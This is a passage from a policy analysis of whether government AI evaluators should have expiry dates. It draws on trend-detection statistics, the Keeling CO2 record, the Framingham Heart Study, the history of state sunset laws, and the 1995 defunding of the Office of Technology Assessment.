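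Private evaluators have no duty to keep a series complete. METR makes about six attempts at each task per model, and an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, including repairs to broken tests and checks for cheating. It says it cannot promise to cover every important model. In May 2026, its list of models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR prioritizes tests that inform AI risk assessments, but sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. These priorities are reasonable for a research group, but they can leave gaps in a record that governments want to rely on. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that rapid releases and sharply rising computing costs were making it harder for evaluators to keep pace.

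Private evaluators also get early access only if companies volunteer it, as Apollo Research (2026), one such group, noted. Their access would therefore be no more secure than that of CAISI or AISI. Some private evaluators also have financial ties to developers. Epoch AI disclosed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a post about the paper, that Google DeepMind funded the research behind Epoch AI's index and that DeepMind researchers took part. The public code lets others check the method, but a government would have good reason to want an index that no tested company had paid for.

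Confidentiality may be the hardest limit to overcome. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. This lets readers see how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot use the missing evidence to compare one year with the next.

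Private groups could probably maintain a series on the general abilities of public models through a gap of a few years. They are less suited to measuring dangerous biological skills, where the results may be classified, or to running large population surveys that bring in no revenue. If a government closed its evaluator, some private results could help a successor restart the series, but only if the private group and the old evaluator had tested some of the same models before the closure, or the successor could still run a few of the old models.

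## Why slow-emerging risks need more years than a short mandate gives

Some AI risks grow visibly from one model release to the next. Others build up so slowly that an office with a five-year mandate might close before its staff could tell a real change from random variation.

### Fast and slow risks

The length of tasks that models can finish grows about tenfold a year, based on METR's latest estimate of the doubling time. Evaluators can therefore notice a change in models' cyber skills within months, and a single test can reveal a weak safeguard.

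Effects on people usually take longer to measure. Lonely people may be more likely to start using a companion chatbot, so researchers have to follow the same people for some time to learn whether the chatbot made them lonelier. Any loss of skill may also take years to appear, because doctors and programmers who hand work to AI keep their old skills for a while, and people who train with AI from the start need years to reach senior jobs. Employers may stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, and a recession can cause a similar drop in hiring.

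A gradual loss of human influence may be the slowest of these risks. Officials and managers could hand AI systems one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until people could no longer easily take back the power to make them. Researchers have no agreed measure of this. They could count how often staff overrule an AI system, but that number would fall whether the system improved or the staff stopped checking it.

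### How many years of data a trend takes

Scientists who monitor the ozone layer have a similar problem, because a small yearly change can hide in much larger monthly swings. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, set out a formula for the number of years of monthly readings that they need:

*n* ≈ [ (3.3 · *σ* / |*ω*|) · √((1 + *φ*) / (1 − *φ*)) ]^(2/3)

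Here *n* is the number of years, and *ω* is the trend, or how much the quantity rises or falls each year. The noise, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the monthly readings around that trend. The carry-over, *φ*, is the correlation between one month's deviation and the next month's. It is 0 if an unusually high month doesn't help predict the next, and closer to 1 if high months tend to follow one another.

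The number 3.3 comes from the standard of proof. Researchers accept a trend as real if their estimate is at least twice its standard error. Estimates vary by chance, so the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors to pass this test 90% of the time. The standard error is proportional to 1/*n*^(3/2), because a longer series has more readings and covers a longer period. Solving for *n* gives the power of 2/3.

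Suppose the share of adults who rely on a chatbot for emotional support rises by 0.5 percentage points a year, and monthly readings scatter around the trend by 2 points. With no carry-over, the term in brackets is 3.3 × 2 / 0.5 = 13.2, and researchers need 5.6 years of data to detect the trend. With a carry-over of 0.3, they need 6.9 years.

Detecting the trend takes longer still if a change in the measurement, such as a new survey company or a reworded question, shifts all the later readings by an unknown amount. Researchers then have to estimate the jump and the trend from the same data. The worst case is a jump halfway through, which multiplies the time needed by about 1.59, from 6.9 years to 10.9.

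The table gives the time needed for other trends, all with noise of 2 points. Its last column applies the same standard of proof to an annual survey.

| Trend, in points a year | Monthly, no carry-over | Monthly, carry-over 0.3 | Monthly, carry-over 0.3 and an unknown jump halfway | Yearly, no carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 years | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 6 rounds |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 4.3 years | 6.9 years | 9 rounds |
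| 0.5 | 5.6 years | 6.9 years | 10.9 years | 13 rounds |
| 0.25 | 8.9 years | 10.9 years | 17.3 years | 21 rounds |

H.R. 9363 would end its center after five years, before researchers could reliably detect a trend of 0.5 points even without carry-over. S. 2938 would leave about 6.75 years after its start-up period, slightly less than the 6.9 years needed with carry-over. If there were also a jump of unknown size halfway through, detecting the trend would take much longer than either term allows.

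A five-year monthly survey with a carry-over of 0.3 could still detect a trend of about 0.8 points a year, or 4 points in all. A short mandate would therefore be long enough to detect a large change in how people live with AI, but not a change of 2 or 3 points, which would affect millions of adults in a country the size of the United States.

#### Ways to shorten the wait

Larger samples can make up for some of the missing years. If all the noise came from sampling, a survey with four times as many people would have half the noise, and the 5.6 years would fall to 3.5. But more respondents would not remove real fluctuations, such as those in a month when a popular new chatbot comes out.

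AISI's survey of AI companionship would have sampling noise of about 1 point. If AISI repeated the survey every year, it would take six rounds to detect a rise of 1 point a year and nine to detect a rise of half a point a year. H.R. 9363 would leave time for only four or five yearly rounds.

Evaluators can also limit the damage from a change of method by running the old and new surveys side by side for a while, much as they link old and new tests. Weatherhead and colleagues worked through a ten-year series with a carry-over of 0.5 and a jump halfway. The jump made the standard error of the trend 1.8 times what it would have been without one, but a good side-by-side comparison reduced this to 1.2 times.

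Ignoring the jump would be worse. If new wording raised every answer by 2 points halfway through a five-year survey, an analyst who missed the change would find a false trend of about 0.6 points a year, which is larger than the real trend in the example.

Legislators cannot know the right term in advance, because nobody knows the noise and carry-over until the survey has run for some time. For one ozone station, the formula gave 13.6 years, but with only two years of data to estimate the carry-over, the 95% confidence interval ran from 9 to 20 years. Monthly surveys of AI use could be just as hard to plan.

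### Keeling's carbon dioxide record

Good measurement can greatly shorten the time needed to detect a slow change, as happened with carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Measurements began there in March 1958 with equipment that the American geochemist Charles David Keeling had prepared. According to Keeling's *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, the planners had hoped at best for a reliable baseline that someone could check 10 or 20 years later. But the seasonal pattern was so regular that Keeling could roughly estimate the long-term rise after only two years.

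The formula helps explain the difference. Carbon dioxide was rising by about 0.7 parts per million a year. Detecting that rise would have taken about 13 years if monthly readings had scattered by 10 parts per million, but less than two years if they had scattered by 0.5. Scandinavian scientists had set up a network of stations a few years earlier, but their readings varied too much from place to place to establish a trend.

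But some questions needed more than two years of data. By early 1962, Keeling could calculate that about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was staying in the air. Nobody had planned the measurements to study growing seasons, but in the 1990s he used them to show that the northern one had become longer, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons*.

#### The gap of 1964

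Keeling's programme had no expiry date, but it nearly ended several times for lack of money. Its continuous measurements at the South Pole stopped at the end of 1963, partly because of their cost. The Mauna Loa observatory almost closed in 1964, and Keeling blamed disruptions during the threat of closure for a serious gap in the record early that year.

The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) adds that the analyser broke down in the spring of 1964 and that Keeling used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician. The programme needed roughly $100,000 a year at the time. Keeling and his allies obtained enough money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research, to start again.

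The gap in Keeling's record did little lasting harm because he returned to the same site with the same method, and the seasonal pattern was regular enough for others to estimate the missing months. A survey of chatbot use would be harder to resume because chatbot use has no such pattern, and the chatbots might have changed in the meantime.

#### Why sponsors disliked monitoring

NSF officials wanted striking new results and told Keeling they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. They once asked him to separate his basic research from the routine work so that another agency could take over the latter, but he did not reply. At another point, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography, the programme had to promise two new discoveries a year from its records.

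The programme's funding remained insecure despite official praise. In 1965, a panel of the president's science advisers recommended monitoring carbon dioxide "for at least the next several decades", but by 1970 severe cuts threatened the programme again. In 1981, the Energy Department planned to end its support and backed down after a congressional hearing. Keeling's son Ralph, who took over the measurements, had to ask the public for donations in 2013. The American Institute of Physics puts the disputed sum at barely $200,000 a year.

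Removing a sunset clause would not have prevented any of these crises, since all of them were about funding. The programme survived partly because Keeling was unusually stubborn, and partly because a university laboratory could switch sponsors. A government evaluator usually has only one main sponsor. Keeling's success may also make long-term measurement look easier to sustain than it is, because series that ended early rarely become famous.

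### The Framingham Heart Study

In 1948, the US government began recruiting residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, to find out what causes heart disease. The study enrolled 5,209 people aged 28 to 62 and examined them every two years. Its organizers planned to follow them for 20 years, according to *Genetics Analysis Workshop 16 Problem 2*, a description of the study's data.

The first major findings, in 1957, showed that people with high blood pressure developed coronary heart disease almost four times as often as others, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2013). A seven-year limit from 1948 would have closed the study in 1955, two years before those findings. The wait was long partly because of noise and partly because high blood pressure takes years to damage the heart, a delay the trend formula does not include. If heavy use of AI harms people only after years of exposure,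 researchers would have to add those years to the ones in the table.

#### The end of the planned term

Near the end of the 20 years, the National Heart Institute announced that it would phase out the Framingham study, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Heart Study Heard Around the World* (2014). By then, the study had linked heart disease to smoking, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and obesity. Officials could reasonably have argued that it had achieved its purpose.

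The Framingham Heart Study's first long-serving director, Thomas Dawber, raised $500,000 privately to keep it going, according to an obituary in The Independent. Donors included the meat company Oscar Mayer and the tobacco industry. President Nixon intervened in 1971, and a federal contract replaced the private money.

The tobacco industry's research council funded the Framingham heart study to gain control of the data and their analysis, according to UCSF's *Tobacco industry funding delayed data on heart study* (2010). Framingham had already published its first evidence against smoking in 1959, so the title overstates the delay if it refers to that evidence. The evidence better supports the claim that the industry's attacks on Framingham's published work caused several years of confusion about smoking and heart disease. An AI evaluator that lost its public funding and turned to AI companies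 for money would run a similar risk.

#### What an earlier end would have cost

NIH's *The Framingham Heart Study* (2025) lists what researchers learned after the rescue. They linked diabetes to heart disease in 1974 and an irregular heartbeat to stroke in 1983. From the late 1980s, they reported risk factors for dementia. In 1998, they published an equation that estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease.

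Some of these findings could not have been made in 1970, when the youngest participants were about 50. Other studies might have reached the same results later, but only after recruiting new people and waiting for them to age. Framingham also began enrolling the participants' children in 1971 and has now followed more than 15,000 people in all, according to Boston University's *Exercise, Eat Well, Don’t Smoke*.

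Budget cuts still threatened the study. Boston University's *Framingham Heart Study Carries on, Despite Budget Cuts* reported that it lost $4 million in 2013, and that one investigator feared skipping a round of examinations would weaken its relationship with participants. A study that follows the same people may permanently lose some of them if it misses a round, a problem that a survey drawing a new sample each year doesn't have.

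### What studies of AI's effects have found so far

Chatbots have been widely used only since late 2022, so no study of their effects can yet cover much more than four years, and most cover far less.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomized trial of 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonelier people may have used it more. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot, collaborated on the trial.

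Some early evidence on loss of skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after doctors there began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The European Commission and a Japanese public research funder funded the work.

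That is a large drop, but two readings are not enough to tell whether it continued or whether the doctors later recovered. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could also explain part of the drop. Repeating the comparison every year would help, if the doctors still did enough examinations without AI.

Two studies of AI's effect on jobs seem to conflict. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the American payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had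 fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work.

Both results could be right, because employers can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff. The results also come from different countries. Several more years of data would help separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic.

An evaluator with a short mandate could leave much of the research on jobs to others, since tax offices and payroll companies will keep their records anyway. If it can run only one long study, it should probably measure what nobody records automatically, such as loneliness or how well people work without AI.

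### Does AI change too fast for a ten-year study?

The chatbots of 2036 may have little in common with those of 2026. By the time it finished, a ten-year study that began now could have measured the effects of products that no longer existed, and its results might come too late for anyone to act on.

This objection is strong against studies of a particular product but weaker against studies of people, since researchers can define loneliness or unaided skill without mentioning any AI system.

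| Quantity | Does it keep its meaning as AI changes? |
|---|---|
| Share of adults who use a chatbot | Poorly, because chatbots may merge into phones and office software |
| Employment in jobs "exposed to AI" | Poorly, because researchers judge exposure by what current models can do |
| Employment and pay by age and occupation | Mostly, though occupations themselves change |
| Loneliness, or hours spent with other people | Well, if the questions stay the same |
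| Performance on a fixed task without AI | Well, as long as the task still matters |

The Framingham Heart Study had a milder version of this problem. In 1948, doctors left most high blood pressure untreated, but treatment later became common. Researchers could still compare blood pressure and deaths across the decades, although they had to track who was taking medicine. Researchers studying AI could likewise keep the same outcome questions for ten years and update their questions about AI use every year.

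Fast change also makes some effects easier to detect. In the example above, with a carry-over of 0.3, a trend of 2 points a year takes 2.7 years to confirm, compared with 6.9 years for a trend of half a point a year. If AI transforms people's lives quickly, a study that has already measured a baseline will detect the change quickly.

The objection remains strong when it comes to causes. A ten-year study might find that people had become worse at writing without help, but researchers would struggle to tell which AI systems were responsible, or whether schools had stopped teaching the skill. They would normally compare users with non-users, but as AI spreads, non-users become fewer and less typical, and eventually there may be no useful comparison group. An evaluator that waited for a permanent mandate before taking its first measurements could lose that comparison.

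## What the record of sunset laws shows

US states have put expiry dates on public bodies for 50 years, and legislatures have renewed most of those bodies. Many of the ones they closed were small licensing boards or committees that had already stopped working. This suggests that an expiry date seldom ends an active agency but regularly gives legislators and lobbyists a chance to change one.

### Colorado's law and its spread

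Colorado passed the first state sunset law in April 1976. The citizens' group Common Cause promoted the idea as a way to make officials more accountable and to remove regulation that served a trade instead of the public. Under the law, a licensing board would close unless its supporters got a bill passed to keep it. Legislators who wanted to close a board no longer had to get a bill past the occupation it licensed.

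John Gardner, the founder of Common Cause, gave a US Senate subcommittee ten principles for sunset laws that year. Among them were that legislatures should review each body every six or eight years and study its work thoroughly before they vote. Gardner also wanted safeguards against arbitrary closures.

In Colorado, a state department reviews each regulatory body before its expiry date, and the legislature must then pass a bill to continue it. If no bill passes, the body gets a year to wind up its work, according to *The Sunset Process* by the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services. The federal chemical-security programme had no wind-up period when its law expired in 2023, so inspections stopped immediately.

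By 1982, 36 states had adopted sunset laws, as Kearney (1990) reported in *Sunset*. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 sunset bills in 1975 and 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, but Congress never passed a general sunset law.

Twelve of the 36 states that had passed sunset laws had repealed or suspended them by 1990. Most of the twelve had part-time legislators with little expert staff, according to Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994). South Carolina abandoned its sunset reviews in 1998 because they cost far more than the state gained by closing programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

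Delaware, Illinois and Nevada were among the 12 states that had dropped out, but all three had sunset reviews again in 2010, according to Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*. The federal government also returned to the idea in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to put expiry dates on many energy rules. Agencies can extend those dates by up to five years at a time (Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025)).

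### What the reviews closed

In *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), a survey for Common Cause, Stephens reported that the 35 states that then had sunset laws had reviewed nearly 1,500 bodies, closed almost one in five and changed about a third. Baugus and Bose later collected results from 11 states, and the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission publishes its own totals in *Sunset in Texas* (2025).

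| Reviews | Bodies reviewed | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 states, 1976–1981 | Nearly 1,500 | 271 | About 18% |
| 11 states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| Texas, 1977–2025 | 603 | 42, with another 54 merged | 7% |

These shares probably overstate the danger to an active agency. When Mississippi scheduled 16 bodies for review in 1980, it found that only one was still functioning. Ohio raises the 11-state average because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Four of the 11 states closed nothing in 48 reviews.

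Closing an agency does not always end its work. In 2025 the Texas legislature abolished the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass the bill to continue it, but moved the lottery to another department. Daniels reported that Florida closed 90 bodies under its sunset law and created 104 new ones.

Closures also became rarer after the first few years. States had closed 271 bodies by 1982 and about 325 by January 1989. If both surveys counted the same way, the states closed only about 54 over the next seven years. The first reviews had probably removed the bodies that were easiest to close.

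Reviews changed many more bodies than they closed. Legislatures added members of the public to licensing boards, for example, and Florida tightened its medical board's disciplinary procedures. In a third of the states that Stephens surveyed, officials had seen agencies improve their work before a review began.

Most studies of sunset laws count closures, renewals or money. They do not record whether a closed body's data survived or whether a long series of measurements ended, so they cannot show how much measurement has been lost because of expiry dates. The chemical-security programme is a rare case in which auditors later looked for the old data and found them unusable.

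### How Texas counts its savings

Texas has one of the best-known sunset programmes. Its commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews most agencies every 12 years. The commission estimates that its reviews have saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it.

The total includes new revenue as well as lower spending, and it relies on estimates of what each change will save. In 2025, the commission added about $135 million for the next five years. Nearly all of that depends on a forecast that the prison system will save $147 million by placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner. The commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) puts only $1.5 million of those savings in the first two years. Its *Compliance Report* (2025) shows that the 2025 changes together would increase state spending by $1.8 million over those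 two years.

The $17 return also leaves out the time that agencies and legislators spend on reviews. A Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite put the return in Texas at $27 per dollar for the 27 years to 2009. The two figures imply a return of about $9 per dollar since 2009, although the calculations may use different methods. A lower return would fit the decline in closures, since there would be less waste for later reviews to remove.

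Jonathan Waller's 2009 dissertation found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with sunset laws and states without them, according to Baugus and Bose. This is some evidence that the laws don't save a lot of money, but states with more waste may have been more likely to adopt them, which could hide a real saving.

Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, tried to isolate the effect of sunset laws by comparing states before and after adoption. They estimated that the laws raised economic output by $14,000 per person, or about 60%. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes their research but gives $9,000, or 27%, and says the effect was much smaller when they excluded poorly matched states. Even the lower figure is hard to believe for laws that mostly led to reviews of small boards. The finding that gains tapered off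 about five years after adoption is more plausible.

### Does a deadline make legislators think again?

The political scientist Robert Behn expressed early scepticism in his 1977 essay *The False Dawn of the Sunset Laws*. Kearney's survey of states in 1988 and 1989 was more favourable, and found that changes to agencies mattered more than closures. Later legal scholars debated temporary laws in general, mostly by analysing how legislatures work and examining particular laws.

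In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) made a broad case for temporary laws. Legislators responding to a new risk often know little about it and may overreact because voters are frightened. A temporary law lets them act immediately and decide again when they know more. Gersen therefore thought laws on newly recognized risks should usually be temporary.

This argument applies better to rules about AI than to an office that measures it. An expiry date gives Congress a chance to correct a burdensome rule, but letting an evaluator expire will leave legislators with less information for their next decision about AI.

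Gersen also used a simple model to compare a temporary law with a permanent one. Suppose a law produces a benefit *v* each year, and people value each year's benefit at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's. A permanent law is then worth

*v* / (1 − *δ*)

and a law that lasts *T* years and is never renewed is worth

*v*(1 − *δ*^*T*) / (1 − *δ*)

With *δ* = 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10*v* and a five-year law 4.1*v*. Tests before a model's release fit this calculation fairly well because they are useful at once, but a long survey does not, because its early readings may be worth little without the later ones. If a survey produces its first useful result in year seven, it yields no benefit under a five-year law that nobody renews.

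#### Congress and expiring programmes

A deadline can at least put a subject back on the agenda. In *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), the political scientists Scott Adler and John Wilkerson found that expiring programmes account for much of Congress's work and influence when it revises old laws. But Congress can also let the date pass and keep funding the programme, as it has done with hundreds of expired authorizations of appropriations. Legislators who vote on time may extend the old text unchanged.

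After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress put expiry dates on several new surveillance powers so that it could reconsider them in calmer times. Berman (2013) found in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that the deadlines did not lead to serious reassessment, partly because presidents had so much influence over security policy. Berman thought the expiry dates had made things worse by persuading worried legislators to vote for powers that then became entrenched.

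Two years later, in 2015, Congress did use a deadline to restrict surveillance. It ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed. The agency had relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had renewed seven times. The reform needed both the deadline and Snowden's disclosures, according to Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine*.

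Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, defends expiry dates by looking at laws without them. Congress authorized military force against the perpetrators of the September 11 attacks in 2001 and against Iraq in 2002, and set no end date for either. Lauenroth argues that a deadline would almost certainly have led Congress to narrow the 2001 authorization. Nobody can test this directly, but the phone-records case makes it believable, provided that legislators had also received new information.

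A debate over renewing an AI evaluator would also need public evidence. If CAISI still could not publish its assessments of American models, most members of Congress would have to judge it without seeing much of its work. They might then renew it out of habit or drop it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its measurements.

#### Easier to pass, harder to keep

Berman considered it dangerous that sunset clauses made these laws easier to pass, because the laws restricted civil liberties. Supporters of an AI evaluator might welcome the same effect, since a legislator who would reject a permanent office may accept a five-year one. A temporary office is also better than none if it can start measurements that someone else could continue.

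Supporters of a temporary office would have to win a second vote to keep it, perhaps when public worry about AI had faded or another party controlled Congress. Supporters of a permanent office would only have to block a repeal, which is usually easier than passing a new law. But Gersen concluded that neither type of law necessarily takes more political effort overall, because a temporary law usually meets less opposition at first.

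### What renewal costs

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argued that Congress should normally avoid temporary laws. Each deadline lets legislators seek support from groups that need the law renewed, and lets those groups ask for changes in return. Legislators also use expiry dates to make policies look cheaper, since a tax cut that ends soon has a lower official cost. This is largely why the number of federal tax provisions with end dates grew from about 20 in the early 1990s to more than 100 a decade later.

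A sunset deadline can create a lot of leverage, as it has in Texas. The governor called a special session in 2017 mainly because the legislature had not renewed several agencies, according to the Texas Comptroller's *The Texas Sunset Review Process*. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that special interests used renewal bills to expand government. Senator Rand Paul gained similar bargaining power from the repeated expiry of the 2015 cyber law.

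Gersen argued that these repeated negotiations give lobbyists more reason to tell the truth, because they know they will need legislators' trust again. This works only if legislators can discover when a lobbyist has misled them, which may be difficult when AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models.

The companies an evaluator tests may be among the few groups that lobby for its renewal. OpenAI has already lobbied for more money for CAISI. If the office needed that support every few years, its managers might be tempted to soften a critical finding as the vote approached. A permanent office could face the same pressure over its yearly budget, but a sunset would add to it.

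#### Reviews and planning

Reviews also take time. In the early 1980s, half the states complained that their reviews took too long, although the typical review needed only about 500 hours of staff time, roughly a quarter of one person's working year. Some states had scheduled too many reviews at once. In 1977, Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours.

Other states made the work more manageable. Tennessee gave the review of its mental health department 6,000 hours and the reviews of four farm boards fewer than 50 hours combined. Colorado considered repealing its law in 1981 but instead lengthened the review cycle from six years to ten. March (1982) concluded in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976-1981* that the state's reviews became cost-effective after some early mistakes.

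Kysar also objected that temporary laws make it hard for officials and companies to plan. Gersen had argued four years earlier that a distant deadline has little effect until it gets closer, because people treat the law as permanent. A 12-year term would therefore disrupt an evaluator much less than the three-year term in the draft Great American AI Act. But annual appropriations would limit its plans under either term.

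Kysar's objections apply less strongly to emergencies and experiments. Congress could reasonably treat a new kind of AI evaluator as an experiment and give it an end date to test whether the office is useful. That would be a poor reason to limit the office's studies to the same number of years.

### A commission that was meant to end

An end date works well for some bodies. In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study how the United States should use AI for defence and compete with other countries. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the 15-member commission. Congress gave it until October 2020 and later extended the deadline by one year.

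The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. Its main product was a set of recommendations, some of which Congress had already put into law. Members and staff could finish the job and leave because nobody needed them to repeat a measurement the following year.

Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private non-profit, to continue the work. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became the project's head, so it kept much of the staff's knowledge. But the project had no mandate from Congress and could choose its own subjects.

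An AI evaluator could use the same approach for a single inquiry, such as how government should test AI agents. The approach would be much less suitable for tracking benchmark results over time, since a private successor could lose access to classified results and unreleased models.

### What carries over to a small testing office

The closure rates of state boards are a poor guide to whether CAISI would be closed. Many of those boards licensed an occupation whose members could lobby for the board, and pressure from professions was the main reason legislators rejected reviewers' advice. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and outside support can resist change more easily. CAISI has some support from AI companies and safety groups, but no large group of people depends on it for a licence or a payment.

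CAISI is active and works on a prominent subject, unlike the dormant boards that states found easy to close. The state record therefore gives no clear reason to expect Congress to close CAISI at the first deadline.

The risk of closure would still grow with each deadline. If an office had an 11% chance of closing at every review, the rate in the 11-state sample without Ohio, it would have a 63% chance of surviving four reviews in 20 years. On a 12-year cycle, it would face one review in that time and have an 89% chance of surviving it. The real probabilities are unknown, but frequent deadlines are a greater threat to a 20-year study than infrequent ones.

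A review might also come too early to judge such a study fairly. Almost half of the states told Stephens they lacked good measures of what their agencies achieved. An evaluator can easily count its tests and reports, but a survey of slow social change may still be inconclusive after five years, and reviewers could wrongly conclude that it has failed.

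## How the Office of Technology Assessment was closed without a sunset clause

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied the effects of technologies for Congress, which closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. The 1972 law that created OTA had no end date, and Congress has never repealed it. The case shows that a small expert office can disappear even when its legal mandate is permanent.

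### A permanent office for Congress

In the 1960s, members of Congress often had to judge technical projects on the advice of the scientists and officials who wanted to run them. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The idea of technology assessment had come from worries about environmental damage, but Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concluded that Congress created OTA mainly to get technical advice from outside the executive branch.

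*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (U.S. Congress, 1972) authorized up to $5 million for the first two fiscal years and "such sums as may be necessary" after that. OTA therefore had neither a sunset clause nor an expiring authorization of appropriations. Congress only had to renew its yearly appropriation to keep the office open.

The law put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, plus the director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the two chambers. Committee chairs and the board could order studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Other members of Congress could not order studies. To stay neutral, OTA set out several policy options and their likely consequences in its reports without recommending one.

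OTA's appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Adjusted for inflation, it roughly quadrupled by 1992 and then fell slightly. OTA reported 42 staff in 1974 and 151 in 1977. Congress then capped the number of employees at 130 and raised the cap to 143 in 1985. Counts of about 200 staff in the early 1990s probably include contractors.

OTA produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to background papers and workshop proceedings. In its last years, it released about 50 a year. According to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), a major study normally took 18 months to two years.

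### Complaints before 1995

OTA had critics in both parties long before it closed. In 1979, Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat who chaired the subcommittee responsible for its budget, said colleagues kept telling him that OTA duplicated other agencies' work, that its studies ended up in a warehouse, and that its contracts ran late and over budget. OTA replied that most overruns came from changes in the contractors' work. A House subcommittee had concluded a year earlier that OTA's work was essential and that no other office of Congress could duplicate it.

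Conservatives also accused OTA of political bias. In 1984, the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but said that at least one of its divisions had set out to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1988, Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the shield "pernicious and distorted". Representative Rush Holt, a physicist who later led efforts to revive OTA, defended its finding that the technology would not work as claimed, saying the evidence made this clear.

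Congress gave OTA more money over time despite these complaints, but its opponents could use them as arguments when the politics changed.

### The votes of 1995

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the legislative branch's $2.4 billion budget. By March 1995, Senator Connie Mack, the new chairman of the Senate subcommittee in charge of that budget, had said he would end OTA's funding, according to *On the Edge* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, FYI. Closing OTA would provide about 11% of the savings. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, offered to accept a smaller budget, FYI reported.

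| Date in 1995 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | House subcommittee votes on OTA's funding | End it |
| 21 June | House votes on the terms of a $15 million rescue plan | 228 to 201 in favour |
| 21 June | House votes on adding the plan to the spending bill | 213 to 214, so it fails |
| 22 June | House repeats that vote | 220 to 204 in favour |
| 20 July | Senate votes on setting aside its own $15 million rescue plan | 54 to 45 in favour, so the plan fails |
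| 27 July | Negotiators from both chambers agree on a final bill | End OTA's funding |

Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led the House effort to save OTA. His plan would have cut OTA's budget by about a third, eliminated 50 of its 190 jobs and moved the rest into the Library of Congress. The House rejected it by one vote on 21 June. Democrats said that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were still trying to vote, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), from AIP's FYI. After loud protests, the leaders agreed to hold the vote again the next day.

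Opponents could also present the plan as an attack on the Library. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee, said it would take $16.5 million from the Library and leave a quarter of its new holdings uncatalogued. He added that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the plan. The House passed it anyway, as the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows. The Congressional Research Service wrongly states in its history that the plan failed.

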